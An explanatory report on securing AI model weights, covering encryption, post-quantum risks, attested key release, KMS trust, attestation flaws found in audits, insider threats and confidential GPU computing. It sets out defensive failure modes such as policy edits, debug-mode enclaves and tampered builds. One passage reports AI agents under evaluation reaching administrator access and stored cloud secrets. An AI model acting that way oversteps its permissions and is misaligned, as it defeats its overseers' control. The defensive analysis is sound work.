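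Training routinely leaves behind unencrypted copies of the weights. A checkpoint from a few days before the end of training is nearly the finished model. A nightly backup may have copied the weights before anyone encrypted them, and deleting the original doesn't delete the backup. When a program crashes, the system may also save the contents of its memory to disk for engineers to examine. CryptoTensors keeps each decrypted tensor in memory in readable form, as any loader must at some point, so a crash report from a model server could contain much of the model.

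Readable copies of keys do the same damage, and they are easier to overlook. For example, shortly after sealing the disk's passphrase in the TPM, Intel's tutorial has the reader write the unsealed passphrase to an ordinary file named "disk_secret.bkup", because a later exercise needs it. This is harmless in a demonstration, but on a real server, anyone who copied the file would have the passphrase without needing the TPM.

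Finding leftover unencrypted copies is tedious. RAND's table of security controls for model weights includes encryption in storage and in transit, backups in secure locations, and a central inventory of the models in production. An inventory of only production models would miss the engineer's test copy and the old checkpoints, so it has to cover every artifact from which someone could rebuild the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend destroying the unencrypted weights as soon as the encrypted version is ready, since a surviving copy may be easier to steal.

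They also describe a more thorough approach, in which the developer trains and finishes the model inside a trusted execution environment and encrypts it there, so that no readable copy exists outside it. This would keep the weights even from the developer's own staff. The engineer who wanted to try a 4-bit version, for example, would have to run the quantisation program inside the protected environment.

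## How long does a stolen encrypted copy stay unreadable?

A thief who has a model's ciphertext but not its key can keep the copy and wait, because storing a terabyte costs little and someone may eventually leak the key or break one of the algorithms that protected the model. Security engineers call this strategy "harvest now, decrypt later". The NSA, the American signals-intelligence agency, warned on 2 December 2026 that adversaries are "already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once the capabilities become available".

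AES-256 will probably remain unbroken for longer than anyone wants the weights. The data-encryption key (DEK) is more exposed, because it is often sent between machines under a different kind of cryptography that is expected to be broken sooner, and because old keys remain in backups and key services. But a model loses much of its commercial value within a year or two, so a thief who has to wait gains less.

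### Two layers with different lifespans

AES is symmetric: the same key encrypts and decrypts. Two machines must therefore share the key before they can use AES, without an eavesdropper learning it. Public-key cryptography solves this with pairs of keys. Anyone may know the public key and encrypt with it, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt the result. The most common methods are RSA, which relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and elliptic-curve cryptography, which relies on a related problem about points on a curve.

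A typical weight-encryption scheme uses both symmetric and public-key cryptography. AES encrypts the weights and usually wraps the data encryption key (DEK) too. Whenever a server loads the model, the key management service (KMS) has to send it the unwrapped DEK over the network. The two machines typically use elliptic curves to agree on a temporary session key, which the KMS uses to encrypt its reply. Some systems also wrap the DEK directly under a recipient's public key.

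Someone who records such a session and later breaks the elliptic-curve step can work out the session key, read the DEK and decrypt the stolen weights without breaking AES. The recording is only a few kilobytes. Every server fetches the same DEK whenever it loads the model, so recording one of thousands of sessions is enough.

A large quantum computer would affect the two layers very differently. Against AES, the main threat is Grover's algorithm, a general method for searching through N possible keys. It starts with all the keys equally likely, and each step shifts some probability towards the right one. After k steps, the chance of reading out the right key is

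$$P = \sin^2\big((2k+1)\,\theta\big), \quad \text{where } \sin\theta = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}$$

With four possible keys, θ is 30 degrees, and a single step finds the right key with probability sin² 90° = 1. For large N, the search takes about 0.79√N steps. For a 256-bit key, that is 2.7 × 10^38 steps, compared with about 10^77 guesses on ordinary computers.

Each step of Grover's algorithm includes a full AES computation, and the steps have to run one after another, so M machines are only √M times as fast as one. A billion quantum computers running a billion steps a second each would need about 3 × 10^17 years to find a 256-bit key, or 20 million times the age of the universe. The same machines would find a 128-bit key in about five days, which is a good reason to choose 256 bits.

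RSA and elliptic curves have no such margin. Shor's algorithm exploits repeating patterns that a quantum computer can find quickly. To factor 15, for example, it can use the powers of 7, whose remainders after division by 15 run 7, 4, 13, 1 and then repeat. The pattern has length 4, and raising 7 to half that length gives 7², or 49. The number below it, 48, shares the factor 3 with 15, and the number above it, 50, shares the factor 5.

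The numbers in RSA have hundreds of digits, and their patterns are far too long for an ordinary computer to find this way. Shor's algorithm finds them in a number of steps that grows roughly with the cube of the key's length. Doubling an RSA key therefore makes the attack only about eight times as much work, whereas going from 128 to 256 bits in AES multiplies the work of Grover's algorithm by 2^64. A variant of Shor's algorithm breaks elliptic curves. None of these attacks is practical yet. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) cites experts who say that quantum computers are still years from use outside research labs.

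### What ML-KEM replaces

ML-KEM, which NIST standardised in 2024, replaces RSA and elliptic curves for setting up a shared key, but it doesn't replace AES. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) describes NIST's plan as a move to new key-establishment schemes and new digital signatures. The main new signature standard is ML-DSA.

ML-KEM relies on equations with small errors in them. The receiver picks a secret list of numbers s and publishes a random grid A along with the result t:

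$$t = As + e \pmod{q}$$

The error term e stops anyone from solving for s by eliminating one unknown after another, because elimination amplifies the errors until they hide the answer. A sender uses A and t to produce a random 32-byte secret and a message of about a kilobyte that conceals it. The receiver uses s to recover the secret from the message. Both sides can then use the secret as an AES key to protect a session or wrap a DEK.

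The grid has k rows and k columns, where k is 2, 3 or 4 depending on the security level. To speed up computation, each entry is a block of n = 256 numbers with its own rule for multiplication.

Many connections now mix a secret from ML-KEM with one from an elliptic-curve exchange called X25519, so an eavesdropper has to break both. A developer who switches to this hybrid protects every DEK sent from then on, but sessions recorded before the switch remain as weak as they were.

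### The discoveries of late 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published results on lattice problems, the family to which ML-KEM's equations belong. As Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reported, unreleased Claude models found a theoretical quantum attack. It works on structured lattices, like those in ML-KEM, and for a fixed k its running time is

$$n^{O(\log n)}$$

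This grows much more slowly than exponentially with n. But ML-KEM reaches higher security levels by raising k while keeping n at 256, and the computation the attack needs still grows quickly with k.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of outside cryptographers, had two weeks to study the results before publication. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few for the attack to break the smallest version of ML-KEM. Guessing the DEK outright would be much easier for a thief, since it takes at most 2^256 tries.

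That estimate could fall, because follow-up work often shrinks the constants that the formula leaves out. Those constants must account for most of the estimated computation, since n raised to the power log₂ n is only 2^64 when n = 256. CIRG expects improvements soon but doesn't know whether they will make practical systems any easier to break. It also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that build on a result by OpenAI and run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time. Anthropic's work made unstructured lattices, which are less efficient to use, look somewhat stronger.

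The panel still recommends moving to post-quantum cryptography, since far smaller quantum computers could break RSA and elliptic curves. It advises organisations to choose the highest security level they can support, combine schemes with different mathematical foundations, and build systems that let them replace an algorithm quickly. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards.

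The NSA's warning concerns other discoveries, which AI companies disclosed privately to the US government and which affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use". In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, the White House's cyber office (ONCD) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA) said that recent AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, but they are unrelated to the lattice papers and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

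Neither the government nor the companies have said which algorithms are affected. The best public guess is elliptic curves of about 256 bits, including X25519 and the widely used P-256. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, notes that the NSA told organisations to look for elliptic curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521, but accepted P-384 and 3,072-bit RSA as stopgaps. Valsorda also reasons that the attack must run on ordinary computers, because a new quantum algorithm would not be a significant threat without a big advance in quantum hardware, and nobody has mentioned such an advance.

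This evidence is circumstantial. As Matishak and Martin point out, the NSA did not describe the listed algorithms as broken, and none of them is approved for national security systems anyway, so the list may partly restate old rules. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects other hints. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256 was "broken", a word cryptographers also use for attacks far from practical. Matthew Prince, whose company Cloudflare received a briefing, advised people to assume that RSA is affected too.

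If Valsorda is right, a thief who has recorded a session doesn't have to wait for a quantum computer to decrypt it. Valsorda suggests the attack may be barely practical and affordable only to a few organisations. That would not reassure a frontier developer much, because the thief most likely to have recorded the session is a well-funded intelligence agency.

The news touches the parts of a weight-encryption scheme as follows:

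| Part of the scheme | Usual algorithm | Effect of a large quantum computer | Effect of the 2026 discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights encrypted under the DEK | AES-256 | Still out of reach | None reported |
| DEK wrapped inside the KMS | AES-256 | Still out of reach | None reported |
| DEK sent to a server, or wrapped under a public key | Elliptic curves or RSA | Broken | Some algorithms weaker, probably 256-bit curves |
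| The same, after an upgrade | ML-KEM, often with X25519 | No practical attack known | A theoretical quantum attack on ML-KEM |
| Signatures on files, firmware and attestations | Elliptic curves or RSA, later ML-DSA | Old methods forgeable | As for keys in transit |

A forged signature may help an impostor get the key from a KMS, but it does not by itself decrypt a file that a thief already has. The NSA notes that the signature algorithms used to check firmware and establish trust in hardware may be difficult to update during a device's lifetime, so some owners may have to replace the hardware.

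### Changing the keys after a theft

Suppose a developer encrypts a model with a data-encryption key, DEK 1, and wraps that key under a key-encryption key, KEK 1. In February, a thief copies the ciphertext and the wrapped DEK. The developer then changes its keys, either as routine maintenance or because it has noticed the theft.

| Developer's action | What can still open the February copy |
|---|---|
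| March: wraps DEK 1 under a new KEK 2 and keeps KEK 1 | DEK 1 or KEK 1, or KEK 2 together with the newly wrapped DEK 1 |
| April: re-encrypts the weights under a new DEK 2 and keeps the old keys | The same keys as in March |
| May: destroys KEK 1 and every other copy of DEK 1, wrapped or not | Only a recording of DEK 1 in transit, or a break of AES |

The March change takes little work, and many companies make it on a schedule, but it doesn't change DEK 1. Key services commonly keep old KEKs so that customers can still read their backups. If KEK 1 leaks from the service years later, the thief can use it to unwrap DEK 1 and read the model.

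In April, the developer has to re-encrypt the whole terabyte with DEK 2, which protects the model only against later thefts. Someone who breaks into the storage in June will need DEK 2. The developer can't re-encrypt the copy stolen in February because it is on the thief's disk.

Destroying the old keys helps, but the developer has to find them all, including those in backups of the KMS and in the memory of servers that loaded the model before April. It must also re-encrypt any old backups of the model that it wants to keep, or it will lose access to them. And it can't delete a session that the thief recorded in January. If elliptic-curve cryptography protected that session, breaking it reveals DEK 1 directly, even if KEK 1 has since been destroyed.

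Rotating keys is therefore more useful before a theft than after one. If a developer re-encrypts its weights every month and promptly destroys the previous data encryption key, a thief must obtain the ciphertext and the matching key in about the same month, or have recorded the key in transit. Few developers are likely to do this for every checkpoint, but it is feasible for the few files they use to serve customers.

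### How fast a stolen model loses value

The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If a certain level of performance costs C today, then after t years it costs

$$C(t) = \frac{C}{13^{\,t}}$$

At that rate the cost halves about every 14 weeks. If a model costs $10 per task to run when it is stolen, and the thief needs two years to get the key, anyone will by then be able to buy the same performance for about 6 cents per task. The thief's own costs fall more slowly, because chips get cheaper but the stolen model keeps its old, inefficient design. A company that stole the model to compete for customers would therefore lose money by using it.

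The figure describes past benchmarks and could change, especially if developers slow down. It also measures the price of performance, which is only a rough guide to the value of a set of weights. But even if that price fell threefold a year, a model equal to the stolen one would cost 1/243 as much after five years. A thief who has to wait for a large quantum computer will therefore probably end up with weights that are nearly worthless for ordinary commercial purposes, so a key that leaks within months is a much bigger problem.

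The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a simple rule for combining these times. Let x be how long a secret must stay secret, y how long it takes to replace the vulnerable cryptography, and z how long it will be before someone can break it. The secret is safe only if

$$x + y < z$$

The two times on the left are added together because a thief can record a session on the last day before the upgrade. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish migrating their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had previously planned, with critical systems done sooner. That makes y about half a year. If a model's weights matter for two years, the old cryptography has to stay unbroken until mid-2029. If they matter for ten, it has to stay unbroken until mid-2037. Few cryptographers would promise that for elliptic curves, even without the undisclosed discoveries.

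There are good reasons to think some weights do matter for that long. A cheaper model from a developer's website comes with monitoring and refusals, but a thief can remove both from a stolen one. The drop in price therefore makes the stolen model less dangerous only if equally capable models are also available without safeguards. Openly released models may match the stolen model's capabilities within about a year, as they have in the past, but governments or developers could decide to hold back the most dangerous capabilities.

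Weights can also contain secrets unrelated to benchmark scores. A model that a hospital has retrained on patient records may reproduce some of them, and those records remain sensitive even after a better model appears. The architecture and other traces of a developer's methods may help a competitor for as long as the developer keeps using those methods. Someone with the old weights can also use them to find ways around the model's safeguards, then try the same methods on its successor.

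The models that found the undisclosed weaknesses, for example, may stay dangerous for years. Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and tightened security around their most capable models. A thief who decrypted one of those models in 2029 might be able to rediscover the weaknesses and use them against anyone who had not yet upgraded. According to Matishak and Martin, a presidential order of June 2026 set deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for upgrading the most important US systems and gave federal agencies until 2035 to finish.

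By then, others may have that ability too. Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If adversaries find the weaknesses on their own, decrypting the old model will give them little they don't already have.

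## Who can make the system release the key?

A KMS will unwrap a model's DEK for any request that meets its policy. A good policy requires proof that the request comes from approved software in a trusted execution environment (TEE). A thief who already has the encrypted weights doesn't have to break any encryption if they can fake that proof or change the policy.

### From starting the server to receiving the key

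The usual procedure is called attested key release. In the version that Pattern Labs and Anthropic set out in June 2025, it works as follows:

1. The host, which is the ordinary part of the machine outside the TEE, starts the TEE and loads an image, a package of software that can decrypt and run a model. The image contains no secrets, because anyone with a copy could take it apart and find them.
2. The hardware measures the image by computing a hash of it.
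3. The software in the TEE generates a temporary key pair. The private key never leaves the TEE's memory.
4. The hardware signs a report that contains the measurement and the public key.
5. The TEE sends the report and the wrapped DEK to the KMS.
6. The KMS checks the report against its policy, unwraps the DEK, encrypts it under the temporary public key and sends it back.
7. The TEE recovers the DEK with its private key and decrypts the weights.

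The TEE has no network connection of its own, so the host relays all these messages, and an attacker may control the host. The public key therefore has to be inside the signed report. If the host replaced it with its own key, the signature would no longer match and the KMS would reject the request. If the host forwarded the report unchanged, only the TEE could decrypt the reply.

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* adds a nonce, a random number that the verifier sends at the start and the TEE must include in its evidence, so that nobody can reuse an old report. Let m be the measurement, pk the public key, r the nonce in the report and σ the hardware's signature. If A is the list of approved measurements, the KMS releases the DEK only when

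$$\mathrm{Verify}(\sigma,\; m \,\|\, pk \,\|\, r) = \text{true}, \quad r = r_{\text{sent}}, \quad m \in A$$

Real systems check more than this. NVIDIA's verifier checks evidence from both the CPU and the GPU and rejects unexpected firmware, disabled security features, revoked certificates and a GPU in the wrong state.

*Hardware-Enabled Security*, a draft report for NIST (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), describes a prototype that runs an encrypted model on sample health data in Microsoft's cloud. The prototype divides the release of the key among three services. One verifies the hardware's report and issues a token, a key broker checks the token against its own policy, and a key management service (KMS) applies a second, independent policy before it supplies the key. In principle, an intruder would have to get past both policies. But the prototype's sample settings run the broker and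 the KMS on the same machine, and they store the broker's administrator password in a readable file for the model's software to use. Bartock and colleagues warn that a secure system shouldn't keep secrets there.

The policy can be just a few lines of text. An example from AWS names a role, lists the operations it may perform and gives the hash of the approved image. Since decrypting a model now requires authorisation rather than knowledge of the key, anyone who can edit the policy can obtain the DEK.

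### Where the KMS runs, and whom that requires the developer to trust

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the KMS.

| Where the KMS runs | Whom the developer must trust |
|---|---|
| The cloud provider's own key service | The provider, and everyone who can administer the developer's cloud account |
| A machine that belongs to the developer | The developer's own administrators, and the engineers who built the KMS |
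| Inside the TEE | The maker of the hardware, the authors of the software in the TEE, and whoever approves its updates |

The cloud provider's key service is the most convenient, because it may already be able to check reports from that provider's TEEs. But the same company then controls the encrypted weights, the machines that run them and the service that unwraps the key. Providers do restrict their own staff. For example, AWS promises in its service terms that its operators have no access to its Nitro machines, and the security firm NCC Group reviewed the Nitro design in 2023. The promise covers AWS's employees, so it doesn't help if someone takes over the developer's account.

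A developer that runs its own KMS no longer has to trust the provider with the key. But it has to build a system that protects keys and checks attestation reports correctly, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe as challenging, and connect it to the servers over an outside network. This option prevents policy edits through the cloud account, but an intruder with the access of the new machine's administrator could still change its policy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's claim that the option "eliminates the risk of policy edits by a threat actor" therefore seems too strong.

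Putting the KMS inside the TEE is the strictest option, since the TEE generates the key and the key never leaves it. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's two highest security levels effectively require this. It is awkward to run because some TEEs have no permanent storage, so the KMS has to stay on and keep the key in encrypted memory. If every such TEE lost power at once, the developer would lose the key and any model that had no other copy.

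Making the release policy part of the measured software stops a dishonest administrator from editing it, because any edit would change the measurement. But the developer will eventually need to pass the key to an updated version, and whoever can approve that version has much the same power as someone who can edit a policy.

Someone also has to supply the list of approved measurements. In a variant of NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* for clusters of machines, the model's developer defines the release policy, but the security software's supplier and the operator of the machines register the measurements that count as correct. Even a developer that carefully guards its policy may therefore depend on other companies to say which software meets it.

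### How one edit can expose a model

Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who takes over a developer's AWS administrator account. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket and the KMS key that protects them. The key's policy allows only an approved TEE to use it, so the attacker edits the policy to allow themselves as well. The KMS then unwraps the DEK for the attacker, who can decrypt the weights on any computer.

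An attacker who logs in as someone who can remove the attestation check doesn't need to start a TEE, forge a report, or break AES or the hardware. The check is therefore only as secure as that person's password and login procedure.

In some accounts, an administrator can decrypt without even editing the key's policy. AWS creates a default policy for a new key if the customer doesn't supply one, and the default gives the owning account full access, including the right to decrypt. Adding a rule for approved TEEs alongside the default would restrict nothing, because AWS grants a request if any rule allows it and none forbids it. AWS recommends narrower permissions and shows how to exclude decryption from the account's general rights. This stops an administrator from decrypting by accident or on impulse, but one who can still edit the policy can restore the right.

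The usual remedy is two-person approval, in which two people using separate credentials must approve a policy change before it takes effect. The approval system has to be outside the control of the administrators it restricts. If a cloud administrator can switch it off, or create a second account and approve their own request, an attacker with that administrator's login can too.

Cryptography can enforce a similar rule. Shamir's secret sharing splits a key into shares so that any k of them recover it and fewer than k reveal nothing. To require two shares, pick a prime p and a random number a, treat the key as a number S, and give person x the value

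$$f(x) = S + a x \pmod{p}$$

If p = 17, S = 7 and a = 3, the first three people get the shares 10, 13 and 16. The first two can subtract their shares to find that a is 3, and then that S is 10 − 3 = 7. The first person alone knows only that S + a = 10 modulo 17, and every S from 0 to 16 fits some value of a. A real system uses a prime larger than any possible key.

Containment Chamber's *AWS Setup for Enclave*, the documentation of a small open-source project for guarding keys, applies this to attested release. It recommends protecting the shares with KMS keys in several AWS accounts run by different people or teams. Each account releases its share only to an approved TEE, which rebuilds the master key in its own memory. If two of three shares are enough, one dishonest administrator can't recover the key, and one who deletes their share can't lock everybody else out. The teams should review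 each new software version independently, since copying a careless approval from one account to the next would undo the separation.

All those accounts still belong to one cloud provider. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* mentions a broader arrangement in which outside parties check the trusted code and run their own key servers. Anthropic describes this as early research and has not announced a product based on it. Involving an outside party would make theft by a single company's staff much harder, but the developer would need that party's cooperation to start a server or install an urgent update.

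### Debug mode and old images

An attacker doesn't need to change the policy if it already accepts an unsafe configuration. The simplest example is debug mode, which engineers use to inspect a program while it runs. A TEE is supposed to prevent such inspection.

On AWS, a TEE in debug mode reports zeros in place of the measurements of its image, operating-system core and application. A policy that requires the real hash will refuse such a report, but an engineer might loosen the policy to accept zeros during testing and forget to tighten it again. The policy would then accept any program in debug mode, including one that an attacker wrote to print out the key. Prowler's *kms_key_enclave_debug_attestation_detected*, the description of an automated check for cloud accounts, calls a debug-mode TEE that uses a key "functionally equivalent to no enclave at all". By default, the check searches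 the last 90 days of logs for key requests from debug-mode TEEs. A developer should also ban debug mode on production machines and test with a separate key that doesn't protect real weights.

Old images are harder to deal with because they were once approved. Suppose a developer approves version 1 of its software, later finds a serious flaw in it, and installs version 2 everywhere. If the policy still lists version 1, an attacker who controls a suitable host can start that version in a genuine TEE. The hardware correctly reports an approved measurement, the KMS releases the DEK, and the attacker uses the flaw to read it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" and describe the consequences as devastating.

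The developer can prevent this through revocation, which means removing version 1's measurement from the policy. This happens as soon as the last legitimate server has stopped using that version, or sooner if the flaw is serious enough to justify interrupting service. If someone may already have exploited the flaw, the developer also needs to re-encrypt the weights with a new DEK, because removing the measurement doesn't affect a key that has already been released.

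Operators keep old measurements because new software sometimes fails and they want to return to the previous version quickly. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* advises operators to "preserve rollback values" when they update an image. This is sensible for reliability, but it is safer to keep those values in a change record than in the live policy, and to require the usual approvals before anyone restores them.

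WhatsApp had a similar problem before it launched Private Processing, which runs AI features such as message summaries inside TEEs. The system protects users' messages rather than model weights, but a user's phone checks the server's attestation report before sending anything, much as a KMS does before releasing a key. According to heise online's *Writing Help*, audits by NCC Group and the security firm Trail of Bits both found that the system didn't check whether the approved software was still current, so an attacker could have kept using a vulnerable version indefinitely. CyberInsider's *WhatsApp's AI system passes security audit but with asterisks* reports that WhatsApp's owner, Meta, fixed the problem during NCC Group's audit.

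### Reports that pass a faulty check

A correct policy gives little protection if the program that applies it has bugs. For example, if a KMS verifies signatures incorrectly, an attacker could load a malicious image and still pass the check. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes subtler mistakes in a system that a large company had built with some care. The auditors found 28 issues, eight of them high-severity.

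Several of the flaws involved data that the measurement didn't cover. The software read some of its settings after the hardware had taken the measurement, so a malicious insider at Meta could have used those settings to load harmful code without changing the report. The measurement also left out a description of the machine's hardware that the operating system reads as it starts. A measurement shows only that the measured parts match, so the software has to treat everything else as potentially hostile.

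Another mistake was in how the client checked that the processor's firmware had recent enough security updates. It relied on the version number that the firmware itself supplied, so old firmware under an attacker's control could give a newer number. Meta now takes the number from a certificate that the firmware can't alter, signed by the processor's manufacturer, AMD.

The reports also contained no nonce or timestamp, so an attacker who broke into a TEE once and took both the report and the private keys could have posed as that server indefinitely. A copied report is ordinarily of little use without its private key. Including a random value from each new connection in the report prevented this attack. A verifier can also accept reports only from processors that the developer is known to control, which helps if someone extracts the signing key from a chip elsewhere and uses it to forge reports.

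Before launch, Meta fixed 16 of the issues completely and four partly, and chose not to fix eight minor ones. Trail of Bits attributes the problems to implementation rather than to the idea of a TEE, and reasonably expects other companies to repeat them. This matters when choosing a KMS, because a developer that builds its own has to write this checking code itself.

The auditors recommend negative testing, or sending the system bad inputs and confirming that it refuses them. Ordinary tests tend to miss these bugs because a KMS that approves every request will pass any test that uses only valid reports. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* lists suitable tests, which use an unapproved image, altered launch settings, expired certificates and a GPU outside its confidential mode. The server should end up without a key in each case. It should also end up without one when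 the KMS is unavailable, because a system that falls back to a stored key during an outage gives attackers a reason to cause an outage.

### Compromised builds and leaky software

Attestation proves that a server is running a particular image, but not that the image is safe. A build system turns the engineers' source code into the image that the TEE loads. An attacker who has taken over the build system can add a few instructions that copy the DEK to a file outside the TEE, and the developer will then measure and approve the altered image. After that, the KMS will release the key to the altered image and refuse it to a clean one.

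An attacker who compromises the build system can alter the image without touching the source code, so reading the source won't reveal the change. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend reproducible builds, in which the same source always produces a bit-for-bit identical image. Two teams can then build the image on separate systems and compare hashes. If an attacker has compromised only one of the systems, the hashes will differ and nobody will approve the image.

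Making a build reproducible takes some work because compilers and packaging tools often insert dates or file paths into their output, and one different byte changes the hash. The developer has to remove such differences when compiling the program, packaging it with its libraries, and producing the final image. Trail of Bits found that WhatsApp had made progress but that full reproducibility remained difficult. Where it isn't possible, specialists can use analysis tools to compare the finished program with its source, but this is slower and less certain.

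Reproducible builds also fail if both teams start from the same tampered tools or code, such as a compiler, because their images will match and contain the same hidden code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 talk in which Aumasson and Merino showed that the build tools for one kind of TEE came from the vendor's website over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have replaced them. The two companies advise developers to vet their tools and keep outside code in the image to a minimum.

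An image can also leak weights without sabotage. The software in the TEE has to be able to decrypt the weights, so a bug that lets an attacker run their own instructions there exposes the weights. The bug might be in the code that reads users' prompts, or in one of the large general-purpose libraries that most AI servers use. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists both vulnerable inference code and a malicious image supplied by the model's own developer as things its design doesn't protect against.

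Anthropic proposes making the trusted part small. A loader in a separate virtual machine decrypts the data and passes it to the AI chip, while most of the inference software runs outside and never handles readable weights. Engineers can then change the outer software often without rechecking whether it might leak the weights. The loader accepts only programs signed by a build server, which is supposed to ensure that several engineers have reviewed the code. This makes the build server's signing key extremely valuable, because an attacker who could use it would not need to alter any policy.

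Anthropic also suggests limiting how much data can leave a server that holds readable weights. The DEK is small enough to leak despite such a limit, so the loader should erase it after decrypting the weights.

### People and AI agents with valid access

Some of the people who run the system can release the key as part of their ordinary work. Pattern Labs and Anthropic include in this group everyone who is allowed to use the KMS for decryption or edit its policy. They note that an attacker may recruit such a person, trick them, take over their computer or find a leaked access token. The KMS receives the same valid request in all these cases. NVIDIA's threat model explicitly excludes a compromised administrator of the attestation or key-release service.

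Dividing the work between two groups helps. In NVIDIA's model, the people who run the machines get no keys, and the people who run the key service have no administrative access to the machines by default. A dishonest key administrator could release the DEK but would still need the encrypted weights. This protection therefore depends on storage permissions that keep key administrators from reading those weights.

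Logging key releases makes misuse visible. A server normally needs the DEK only when it loads the model, so every release should correspond to a server start. If 40 servers started on a given day and the KMS released the key 41 times, someone should investigate the extra release. The log must record who made each request, which key they requested and which version of the policy applied. Administrators whose actions it records must not be able to delete it.

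A log can't prevent theft by itself, because the system releases the DEK in a fraction of a second, long before anyone reads the entry. An immediate alert may still help a lot if the thief hasn't yet copied the weights, since the defenders can cut off access to the storage and re-encrypt the model. Disabling the key in the KMS also helps in an emergency, but it only stops servers from loading the model afterwards. Servers already running the model keep the readable weights in memory until someone shuts them down.

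For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the KMS offline by default and connecting it only when a server has to load the weights. An attacker with stolen credentials then has to wait for one of those periods, when staff are likely to be watching. This suits a model that runs on a few machines for a small group of users. A service with 2,000 servers that each restart once a month needs a key about every 22 minutes, so its KMS would hardly ever be offline. Pattern Labs and Anthropic allow the connection to be made automatically or by hand, but most of the benefit disappears if any request can trigger it.

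AI agents are a new kind of insider. Companies give agents credentials so that they can write code, repair servers and manage cloud accounts, and a KMS treats an agent's request like one from the engineer whose role it uses. An agent may also find credentials that nobody meant to give it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026 agents under evaluation gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters and reached cloud secrets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents could read 956 stored secrets.

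The remedies for human insiders also apply to agents, with some adjustments. An agent can try thousands of permissions in the time a person takes to try one, so credentials should expire quickly and cover only the current task. Few agents need to edit a key policy. For two-person approval, both approvers must be people, because two copies of the same model may make the same mistake or cooperate. A single agent that has found two engineers' passwords can also supply both approvals. Requiring each approver to touch a physical security key makes this much harder, as long as the approvers read what they are approving.

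## Can the weights be read while the model is running?

Once the key management service releases the data encryption key, the server decrypts the weights and keeps them readable while it serves customers. On an ordinary server, anyone who controls the operating system can copy them then. Confidential computing prevents this, but an attacker could still get the weights by exploiting a flaw in the protected software or gaining physical access to the machine.

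### From the disk to the GPU

On an ordinary server, a program decrypts the weights into main memory and copies them to the GPUs' memory (HBM) over PCIe, the connection between the processor and the GPUs. The server's administrator can read main memory, and so can the hypervisor, the software that divides one machine among several cloud customers. The host can normally read GPU memory over PCIe too. Someone with physical access to the machine can attach a PCIe analyser, a common instrument for testing new hardware, and record the weights as they cross the connection.

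With confidential computing, the model runs in a confidential virtual machine (VM), a TEE that contains a whole operating system. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs rely on either Intel's version (TDX) or AMD's (SEV-SNP). Each confidential VM has its own temporary AES key. A circuit in the processor encrypts data sent to the memory chips and decrypts it when it returns, so programs inside the VM work with plaintext while the memory bus carries ciphertext.

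The GPU doesn't have that key, and the processor won't let it read the VM's private memory. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe how the two sides set up keys of their own. As the system starts, the driver in the VM and the firmware in the GPU carry out a Diffie–Hellman exchange, which gives both a shared secret without sending it over the link. The weights then travel as follows:

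1. Software in the VM decrypts a piece of the model with the DEK.
2. The driver encrypts that piece again with AES-256-GCM under a session key and puts the result in a bounce buffer, an area of main memory that the host can read.
3. The GPU fetches the ciphertext over PCIe, checks its tag and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory.

Both ends count the messages and use the count in the nonce, so the GPU rejects an old message that an attacker sends again.

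A firewall in the GPU keeps the host out of the protected region. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this firewall on an H100, a Hopper chip, by trying to read all 4.2 million positions in the GPU's control registers. With confidential computing off, about 8% of the reads returned data. With it on, 1,042 did, or 0.02%. NVIDIA doesn't document what those registers contain, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them matter.

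In confidential mode, the GPU also blocks some less obvious ways to read the weights. Servers usually contain a small management computer that lets technicians control the whole machine remotely, and the GPU sends it little beyond the card's health status. The GPU also disables its hardware debugging port and wipes its memory before the next customer gets the card.

| Where the data is | Who can read it on an ordinary server | Who can read it with confidential computing |
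|---|---|---|
| Encrypted file on disk | Only someone with the DEK | Only someone with the DEK |
| Main memory | The administrator, the hypervisor, anyone who taps the memory bus | Software inside the confidential VM |
| PCIe link | The administrator, anyone who taps the link | Only the two ends |
| GPU memory | The administrator, software on the server | Software inside the confidential VM, and perhaps someone who can probe inside the chip's package |
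| Links between GPUs | Anyone who taps them | The same on Hopper; only the GPUs on Blackwell |

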